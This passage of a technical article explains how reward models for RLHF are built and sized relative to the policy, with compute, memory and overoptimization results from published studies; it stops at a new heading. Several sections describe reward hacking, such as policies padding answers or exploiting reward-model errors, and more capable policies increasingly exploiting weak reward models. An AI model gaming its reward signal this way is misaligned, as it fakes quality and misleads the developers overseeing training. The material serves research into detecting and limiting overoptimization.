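# Designing reward models for RLHF: size relative to the policy, and preference data from conversations

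## What a reward model does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as whether a summary is faithful or a reply is tactful. People read pairs of replies and say which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments from many thousands of examples. Its predictions then replace human judgments as the training signal for the language model, which is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

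Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the modern form of RLHF to a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games, using people's choices between clips of play. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to a wide range of requests. The models from the 2022 paper, called InstructGPT, were the direct forerunners of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chat model. For mathematics or code, developers often use a program to check the answer instead of a reward model, but they need a reward model for tasks that a program can't check.

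### The loop, step by step

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow a request. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on about 13,000 prompts for which hired labelers had written good answers. In this first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the examples.

The next step is to sample two or more responses to the same prompt. A language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the responses differ, and some are better than others. Labelers then compare them. Stiennon and colleagues showed people two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at once, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of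 nine contains 36. Both methods produce preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one the labeler preferred.

These labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When they trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labelers, the models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore estimates the preferences of a particular group of people who often disagreed with one another.

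Once the reward model has learned from the pairs, the policy trains against it. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels for this stage. No person reads the responses during training, which makes the method affordable but also makes errors in the reward model matter so much.

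The cycle can then repeat with samples from the improved policy. This is useful because the policy's responses now differ from those the labelers compared, and the reward model has not been trained on comparisons of the new kind of response.

### From a language model to a single number

A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. The output layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

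To build a scalar reward model, developers remove that output layer and put in its place a layer that gives one number. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the computation. Join the prompt and the response into one sequence, run the model over it, take the hidden state at the last position, and multiply it by a column of weights:

r(x, y) = h_last · W

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h_last is a vector of d numbers, and W is a matrix with d rows and one column. The reward is computed from the last position because each position in such a model draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last one covers the whole response. Stiennon and colleagues set the new layer to random values and took everything else from their fine-tuned summarization model. The reward model therefore starts with the summarization model's language ability and only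 has to learn what people prefer.

What ties the number to human judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of judgments would favor A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give about 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference.

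Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the labeler chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Each update raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. That strength is 0.27 if the labeler chose A and 0.73 if the labeler chose B. The model therefore changes little when it already agrees with the label by a wide margin, and a lot when it disagrees, even if the label is wrong.

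The loss determines only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Xiao and Zhu point out that the model learns from pairs but afterwards scores each response on its own. A score of 1.7 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response, strictly speaking one to the same prompt, because the labelers never compared answers to different prompts.

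A generative reward model, by contrast, keeps the language model's output layer and generates its judgment as text, with or without reasoning first. Developers either prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge or train one specifically for the task.

### Training the policy against the score

A policy that chased the score alone could drift far from ordinary language, so most RLHF set-ups also measure how far it has moved. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a prompt x, with π the current policy and π_ref the frozen copy from which it started, it is

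KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

summed over all possible responses y. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, to which the starting model gives 50% each. If the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If it does not move, the divergence is zero. Real responses are far too numerous to sum over, so in practice the training program samples a response from the policy and takes the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the starting model. The measure is not symmetric. In the direction shown here it grows fastest when the policy puts weight on text that was very improbable at the start.

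The standard objective subtracts this divergence from the reward:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β sets how much a response's score is reduced as the policy moves away from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a response that scores 2.0 but has become about 148 times as probable as it was at the start (5 nats) counts as 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states the same problem with a limit K on divergence instead of a penalty, and seeks the policy with the highest expected score within that limit.

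The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This selection still shifts the distribution of responses that users see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence from the policy's original distribution as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for a thousand, so each further nat requires almost three times as many samples.

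Reinforcement learning instead does that work during training, by changing the policy itself. It raises the probability of responses that earn more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that earn less. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the advantage, and the main algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, uses an additional network called the critic, or value function. The reward model scores a response only once it is complete, which may be hundreds of tokens after the choice that made it good or bad. The critic predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come, so PPO can assign a separate advantage to each token. PPO also limits how much any one batch of responses can change the policy. Once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio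 in the intended direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate critic the same size as the policy and initialized it with the reward model's weights. PPO in this form needs four networks: the policy, its frozen starting copy, the reward model and the critic.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected score. If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best response gets an advantage of 1.41, the worst gets −1.41, and the middle two get zero. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Removing the critic saves the memory of one large network but loses the token-by-token estimate, and Lambert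 notes that GRPO usually runs with many more samples per prompt than PPO. Like PPO, GRPO needs a source of scores.

### When the score and the quality part ways

All of these procedures raise the reward model's score, which is not the same as quality. The score that the policy is trained to increase is called the proxy reward. Researchers cannot directly observe what people would prefer across millions of responses, so they often use a fixed reference model in place of human judgment and call its score the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the reference. They used it to label the comparisons for training smaller proxy models, and afterwards they could use it to score any policy trained against those proxies.

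A reward model's scores can differ from human preferences on length. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries through small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was biased toward longer text. A policy trained against such a model can earn a higher score by padding its responses, for example by restating the question, adding a caveat, or repeating the conclusion. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors rather than by giving better responses. Longer answers are not always padded, though. The policies in that study learned to write longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the largest policy's summaries to the human-written references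 about 65% of the time.

Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls. A little padding may do no net harm while the policy is also becoming more accurate, and both rewards rise together. Later the real improvements run out, but the padding continues. Stiennon and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a series of policies, some lightly and some heavily, against an early version of their reward model. Labelers preferred the lightly trained policies to the starting point. With heavier training, quality fell until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

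Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can score well even on new prompts, because the flaw is in the reward model that scores it. Gao and colleagues connect overoptimization to Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Developers setting up this loop have to decide how large the reward model should be relative to the policy. In early projects, Stiennon and colleagues used the same size for the reward model, policy and critic, whereas Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of up to 175 billion parameters. A small reward model takes less compute to run on every response, but the policy may also learn to exploit its errors more easily.

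The other decision is what labelers should compare, and what the reward model should score, in a conversation. In the loop described above, the policy answers a single prompt from a fixed collection and the episode ends. In a chat, each reply affects what the user writes next, and a reply that looks excellent by itself may lead the conversation in a useless direction three turns later.

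## Choosing a size: the reasons and the compute cost

Developers have trained policies against reward models that were almost thirty times smaller than the policy, about the same size, or nine times larger. They gave different reasons, some of which depend on the training algorithm they used.

### Smaller, equal and larger

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters against a single 6B reward model, which was more than four times the size of the smallest policy and about 3% of the size of the largest. A 175B reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. Their version of PPO started the critic as a copy of the reward model, so this instability made the 175B model a poor starting point. It would also have required a 175B critic, and the two together would have greatly increased the compute that PPO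 needed. The 6B reward model trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally strong policies. Using one reward model throughout also made it easier to see how the size of the policy affected the results.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open chat models with up to 70B parameters, gives a reason based on knowledge rather than compute. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chat models so that both would have the same knowledge. Meta's researchers argued that a mismatch could otherwise lead the reward model to favor hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

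A reward model that starts from a chat checkpoint is the same size as that checkpoint, but may not be the same size as the chat model it goes on to train. Meta also found that larger reward models were more accurate than smaller ones trained on a similar amount of data, which is a reason to start from the largest checkpoint available. The paper supports giving the reward model the same knowledge as the policy more clearly than it supports making the two the same size.

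In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained 8B and 14B policies with a 72B reward model, about nine and five times the size of the policies. They chose a large reward model because larger ones were more robust to the unfamiliar responses that a policy writes as training changes it. Their comparison of reward models from 7B to 72B supported the choice. Size did not solve the problem completely, because prompts unlike those in the preference data often made training unstable or made it collapse. They therefore drew the prompts for reinforcement learning from the reward model's own dataset.

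### Does a judge need to know as much as the policy?

Suppose a user asks when a treaty took effect, and the policy samples two answers, one giving the right year with a short caveat and the other confidently giving the wrong year with some invented detail. A reward model that has learned the date from its training text can prefer the first answer. Otherwise, it can judge only by features such as tone, detail and length, and if labelers usually preferred confident, detailed answers, it will probably score the second higher. Training then makes the policy more likely to make things up, even though it was able to produce the right year.

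Meta shared checkpoints between the two models to prevent this danger. That is a rationale for the design rather than a measured effect, and it sets a minimum for the reward model's knowledge but no maximum. A much larger reward model will usually cover what a small policy has learned, even if it comes from a different model family. A drawback of sharing a checkpoint is that the reward model has also learned any false statements the policy learned in pretraining, and may well score them highly.

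The reward model may also have learned a fact, such as a date, that the policy has not. It will then reward lucky guesses, and the policy will learn to guess unless wrong guesses score well below an admission of ignorance. A larger reward model makes this more common, so developers who use one have more reason to check how it scores answers such as "I don't know."

The main argument for a small reward model is that judging is easier than generating. The policy must choose hundreds of tokens in a row, whereas the reward model only ranks finished responses. Many readers can see that a summary leaves out an article's main point without being able to write a good summary themselves. The InstructGPT result fits this argument, since a 6B reward model was enough to train a 175B policy.

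However, that result came from prompts that suited a small reward model. Labelers marked about 57% of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. Ouyang and colleagues also told labelers to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness when labeling the training data. A reward model could predict many of those labels without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

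Judging an answer loses much of its advantage over producing one when the answer is either correct or incorrect, because finding the error in a calculation can take as much work as doing the calculation. Wang and colleagues excluded mathematics and competitive programming from their RLHF prompts because a reward model's scores may be less reliable there than checking answers with a program. In early experiments that included mathematics prompts, the policy's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell by 2%.

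Judging also gets harder once a policy trains against the scores, because the policy learns to produce more of the responses that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 550B model, states that as NVIDIA's policies became larger and more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or less capable. The report gives no figures for this trend, but it gives a reason to doubt that a small reward model that was good enough for InstructGPT would be good enough for a much stronger policy.

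### The cost of scoring a response

By a common rule of thumb, running one token through a model takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about six per parameter, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. For example, suppose an 8B policy writes a 1,000-token response and a 72B scalar reward model scores it.

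| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the response | 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Policy trains on the response | 6 × 8 billion × 1,000 | 4.8 × 10¹³ |
| Reward model scores the response | 2 × 72 billion × 1,000 | 1.44 × 10¹⁴ |

Scoring costs 2.25 times as much as the other two steps together. An 8B reward model would need 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, a quarter of the rest. In general, for a reward model with R parameters and a policy with P, the ratio is

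scoring cost / policy cost = 2R / (2P + 6P) = R / 4P.

A scalar reward model therefore has to be four times the size of the policy before scoring takes as much compute as everything the policy does. With InstructGPT's 175B policy and 6B reward model, scoring takes less than 1% as much compute as the policy.

Developers also have to train the reward model once. Wang and colleagues used 82,000 preference pairs, or 164,000 responses. If each response ran to 1,000 tokens, training a 72B model on them for one pass would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Their reinforcement learning ran for about 800 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt, for a total of about 819,000 responses. Scoring these at 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. On these assumptions, training the reward model takes roughly 60% as much compute as using it for one policy, and a developer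 can reuse it for several policies without training it again.

The calculation leaves out the prompt, which every stage processes along with the response. If each stage processes the prompt from scratch, the ratio hardly changes. But a system that samples eight responses to one prompt can process the prompt once for all eight during generation, while a simple scoring program may process it eight times. This difference matters more in conversations, where the prompt includes every earlier turn and may be far longer than the reply.

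Reasoning that the reward model doesn't score has a larger effect. Many current policies write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Wang and colleagues removed it before scoring, so the reward model read only the final answer. Suppose the 8B policy writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then its 1,000-token answer. The policy's compute rises sixfold, to 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations, while scoring still takes 1.44 × 10¹⁴. The 72B reward model then uses 38% as much compute as the policy instead of 225%. The two use equal compute at 1,250 tokens of reasoning, a length that reasoning models often exceed. For such a policy, a large scalar reward model adds a fairly modest amount of compute.

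Operation counts are also a poor guide to elapsed time. A scalar reward model processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, in one pass. The policy has to write one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. When Meta trained its 70B chat model with PPO, its method of splitting the model across processors worked well for single passes but made generation about 20 times slower, until its engineers gathered the weights on each machine before generating. Scoring with a scalar reward model therefore usually takes a smaller share of the time than of the operations.

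### When the reward model writes its verdict

A generative reward model loses this speed advantage because it also writes token by token. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change from a light calculation to a full language-model workload, and lists DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted generative rewards.

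Their measurements also show how much scheduling affects training time. Some systems run generation, scoring and training in turn on the same processors, and others give each stage its own. In both arrangements, some processors do little while they wait for the last long responses or for a full training batch. Zhao and colleagues built a system that moves processors between stages as the load changes. On 128 processors, it did 1.5 to 2.05 times as much work as the fixed arrangements in the same time. The policy and the reward model stayed the same size, so a developer who finds a large reward model too slow may be able to improve the schedule instead of shrinking the model.

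The number of comparisons can affect compute more than the reward model's size does. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reward model that reads two responses, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives two scores and a ranking. NVIDIA ran it on every pair of responses to a prompt. A group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs, so this method needs 120 written evaluations, while a scalar model would need 16 quick passes.

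That reward model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. It has 235B parameters, of which 22B are active for any one token. If each comparison covers two 1,000-token answers and produces 1,000 tokens of reasoning, one verdict takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and 120 verdicts take 1.6 × 10¹⁶, or about 10¹⁵ for each of the 16 responses. A policy with 3B active parameters would use only 2.4 × 10¹³ operations to write and learn from a 1,000-token answer, so scoring would take about 40 times as much compute. If the policy also wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the factor would fall to about four. Comparing each response with only one or two others would reduce the factor further but make the ranking noisier.

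For mixture-of-experts models, "larger than the policy" can refer to total parameters, which determine memory, or active parameters, which determine compute. In one test, Zhao and colleagues paired a 7B policy with a reward model that had 30B total parameters and 3B active. The reward model needed about four times as much memory for its weights as the policy did, but less than half as much compute per token.

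### Memory, and what changes without a critic

A frozen reward model needs memory mainly for its weights. In 16-bit form each weight takes two bytes, so a 72B model takes 144 GB, or two processors with 80 GB each. Training a model of the same size takes much more. Ouyang and colleagues kept 16-bit weights together with a 32-bit master copy and used the Adam optimizer, which stores two running averages for every weight. A typical setup of this kind needs the following:

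| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72B critic takes about 1.15 TB of memory, and training the 8B policy takes 128 GB. Holding the frozen 72B reward model takes 144 GB, one eighth as much as the critic and slightly more than the policy. These figures exclude working memory for the text being processed.

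This difference explains much of the reasoning behind InstructGPT's small reward model. Because the critic started as a copy of the reward model, the two had the same size, and a larger reward model brought a larger network to train. For each token in PPO, the policy costs 2P operations to generate and 6P to train, and its frozen starting copy adds 2P for the KL penalty, which makes 10P. The reward model costs 2R. The critic costs 8R, of which 2R is for making predictions and 6R for training. If both were the same size as the policy, they would double the total, and the critic would account for four fifths of the increase. With the 6B models and the 175B policy, they added only about 3%. (These figures leave out the ordinary text that InstructGPT also trained on during this stage.)

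Wang and colleagues used GRPO, which has no critic. The reward model then only has to produce scores, so it need not be a good starting point for another network, and most of the extra compute and memory is no longer needed. This removes part of InstructGPT's case for a small reward model. That is an inference from comparing the two methods, as Wang and colleagues justify their 72B model by its robustness and do not mention the memory they saved. Developers who want to keep PPO could get a similar saving by starting the critic from a smaller model, but the critic would then start without what the reward model has learned about preferences.

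Two of InstructGPT's reasons for using a small reward model still apply. A frozen 175B reward model takes 350 GB of memory, and policies trained with a 6B reward model were as strong as those trained with a larger one, a result that does not depend on the critic. Unstable training would still be a concern if it made the scores less accurate, but the largest reward models trained by Meta and by Wang and colleagues were their most accurate.

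### Sizes in open model reports

Since 2024, several reports on open models have described reward models larger than the policy. *Gemma 2* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes one "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" and more focused on multi-turn conversation than the previous reward model. The policies had 2B, 9B and 27B parameters, but the report doesn't give the reward model's exact size. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model from Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. NVIDIA chose a generative model because other researchers had found that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking.

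| Policy | Policy size | Reward model size | Ratio of total sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B | 4.6, 1, 0.03 |
| *Gemma 2* | 2B, 9B, 27B | not stated | about 10 |
| Nemotron-Cascade (Wang and colleagues) | 8B, 14B | 72B | 9, 5 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 30B (3B active) | 235B (22B active) | 8 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550B (55B active) | 550B (55B active) | 1 |

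*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a reward model that started from the same 235B model. NVIDIA trained it to judge by written principles, which let the developers steer the policy's behavior on matters such as safety and how it describes itself. For Ultra, NVIDIA built the reward model on its own 550B model after supervised fine-tuning. Its developers could change the principles between rounds of RLHF without retraining the reward model. A single large reward model can therefore serve several rounds, which spreads out the compute used to train it.

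Three of the five rows come from NVIDIA, so the table is weak evidence of industry practice. The reward model sizes also reflect which models were available. A developer with an 8B policy can build its reward model from someone else's 72B model, but a developer training its own largest model may have nothing larger to start from. Ultra's reward model was the same size as its policy, even though NVIDIA said it aimed to make the reward model bigger, and the 235B model NVIDIA had used before was less than half the size of the new policy.

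## How overoptimization changes with reward model size

Measuring overoptimization requires a second source of judgment that the policy is not trained against. In 2022, research teams at Anthropic and OpenAI each used a second reward model for this instead of human labelers, and varied the size of the reward model that trained the policy.

### Anthropic's split-data test

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split Anthropic's preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other, which served as a test model, much like a held-out test set in ordinary machine learning. Because the policies never trained against the test model, they could not learn to exploit errors that only the test model makes.

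The two scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the model used for training began to give the policy a higher average score than the test model did. This gap eventually appeared in every run.

Bai and colleagues studied how reward model size affects overoptimization, using policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52B reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. This let them compare small policies trained against large and small reward models. The policies with small reward models eventually did poorly according to the 52B test model, and the team concluded that larger reward models were more robust.

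The conclusion rests partly on the finding that larger test models showed bigger score differences between good and bad policies, which is weaker evidence. Bai and colleagues shifted each model's scores to a common average but did not describe rescaling them, so some of the difference may arise only because larger models' scores are more spread out. The 52B test model may also be biased toward policies trained with another 52B model that started from the same pretrained network.

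The team acknowledged that the method can miss overoptimization. If labelers in both halves of the data tend to prefer confident answers, both reward models will learn to overrate confidence, and their scores will rise together while the policy gets worse. Agreement between the scores is therefore not evidence of quality, though a gap between them is evidence of overoptimization. In a separate check on a later policy, crowdworkers compared versions saved at different points in training. The reward model had predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed, but a good part of this discrepancy arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used in training.

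Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy that had gained one point of reward at 1 nat would have gained two by 4 nats. They explained that doubling a small change to the policy roughly doubles its effect on the reward but quadruples the KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the starting policy, so it grows with the square of a small change.

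### Measuring the fall in gold reward

Neither reward model in Anthropic's test provided the ground truth. Gao and colleagues avoided that problem by defining their 6B gold model's scores as the ground truth.

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2B parameters and trained proxy reward models from 3M to 3B, or from 400 times smaller than the policy to 2.5 times larger. They left out two even smaller models that barely beat chance. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The team trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimized against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty, recording the gold reward along the way. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward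 of 1 is an improvement of one standard deviation.

Gold reward rose and then fell with both methods. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the gain from moving away from the starting policy, and β describes how strongly that gain shrinks as the policy moves further. If β were zero, gold reward would rise linearly with d, the pattern Bai and colleagues saw early in training.

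Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support than a good fit, because the team chose it using samples of up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats.

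### Where the peak lies

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting each d into its formula gives the height of the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
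| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Suppose, for illustration, that under best-of-n a small reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a larger one has the same α and a β of 0.20. With the small model, gold reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which equals 4 when n is about 147. With the larger model, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the best n is about 1,400.

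Most of that improvement doesn't require the extra samples. With 147 samples, the larger reward model gives a gold reward of 2 × (1 − 0.20 × 2) = 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the smaller one. Going from 147 to 1,400 samples adds only another 0.05. The curve is also fairly flat around its peak, so a developer who used 1,400 samples with the smaller reward model would still get about 0.94. Overoptimization with best-of-n does little harm in this example because going far past the peak takes more samples than all but a few developers could generate.

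The values of n depend on the formula for the divergence, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves is only an upper bound. The true divergence can be lower when the policy often gives the same response to a prompt. If it always gives the same response, the divergence is zero however many samples a developer draws, but the formula gives 4 nats for 147 samples.

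Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β, because β appears inside an exponential. With α = 1 again, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak, from about 20 nats to 41, and raises the peak gold reward by a quarter, from 1.79 to 2.24. This one-eighth cut in β gives the same proportional gain as the one-fifth cut in the best-of-n example.

These larger divergences are typical of reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n chooses among responses from the starting policy, while each PPO update builds on the last. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The same KL divergence therefore means different amounts of optimization under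 the two methods, and a safe limit for one does not carry over to the other. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look much more alike, although PPO gave less gold reward than best-of-n at low proxy scores and later reached a higher peak.

### What a larger reward model changes

For both methods, β fell as the reward model grew, so the gold reward reached a higher peak and the policy could move further from its starting point before quality declined. Under best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every reward model from 3M to 3B parameters, so their fitted curves differed only in β.

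The coefficients followed approximately logarithmic trends, so each tenfold increase in reward model size changed them by about the same amount. Going from 3M to 30M parameters helped about as much as going from 300M to 3B, although the second step adds a hundred times as many parameters. A developer could train several small reward models and use these trends to estimate the peak gold reward for a large one.

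The trend ran smoothly through 1.2B parameters, the size of the policy. The paper reports no bend there, though one might have appeared if matching the policy's size had some special benefit, such as shared knowledge. Reward models smaller than the policy were useful but were overoptimized sooner, and the one larger than the policy continued the gradual improvement.

The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because a coefficient that falls by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in reward model size would eventually reach zero, and overoptimization would disappear. All the proxies were smaller than the 6B gold model, so the experiment did not test reward models as large as the model that labeled their data. People's preferences may also be harder to predict than a 6B model's, in which case a reward model trained on them would need to be larger than these curves suggest.

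Like a larger reward model, more preference data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the effect of data was harder to describe neatly than the effect of size.

### A larger policy with the same reward model

If overoptimization depended on the ratio of policy size to reward model size, a larger policy would exploit a given reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues tested this by training two policies against the same 12M-parameter reward model, one 100 times its size (1.2B) and the other 500 times its size (6B).

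The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. It moved less far from its starting point in a given number of training steps, so it did not overoptimize in fewer steps either. Results were similar with a 3B reward model.

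Their tentative explanation draws on earlier work that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. On this view, a larger policy starts out better because it more accurately models the human-written demonstrations it learned from, but it does not optimize harder against the reward model.

In these experiments, the reward model's own size affected overoptimization much more than its size relative to the policy did. This supports InstructGPT's use of a single 6B reward model for policies of very different sizes. It fits less well with NVIDIA's later observation that more capable policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, one five times the size of the other, and described this part of their work as brief. Neither policy was capable enough to deliberately look for flaws in its reward model, and Gao and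 colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for policies that were.

### What a KL penalty does to the curve

In another set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, with both the policy and the reward model at 1.2B parameters.

A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but its gold reward there was the same as an unpenalized policy's when it passed through that divergence during training. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, which ends training before gold reward declines.

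The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. Because this widened the gap between the two, the team ran its other experiments without a penalty. A developer who looked only at the proxy reward could easily have concluded that the penalty was producing better policies.

Gao and colleagues added that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and that they mostly used the default settings for PPO. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, and seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues did not know why.

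A later experiment supports the comparison with early stopping. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a 1.4B policy with PPO against a single 44M reward model. A penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but left the policy with a significantly lower gold reward. When they combined several reward models, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to eliminate overoptimization with no notable loss of gold reward.

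Even if a penalty only stops training early, it is useful, because a developer who cannot measure the gold reward does not know when to stop. But the best result under a penalty is still the peak of the gold reward curve, and raising that peak takes a better reward model.

### Why random error cannot explain the fall

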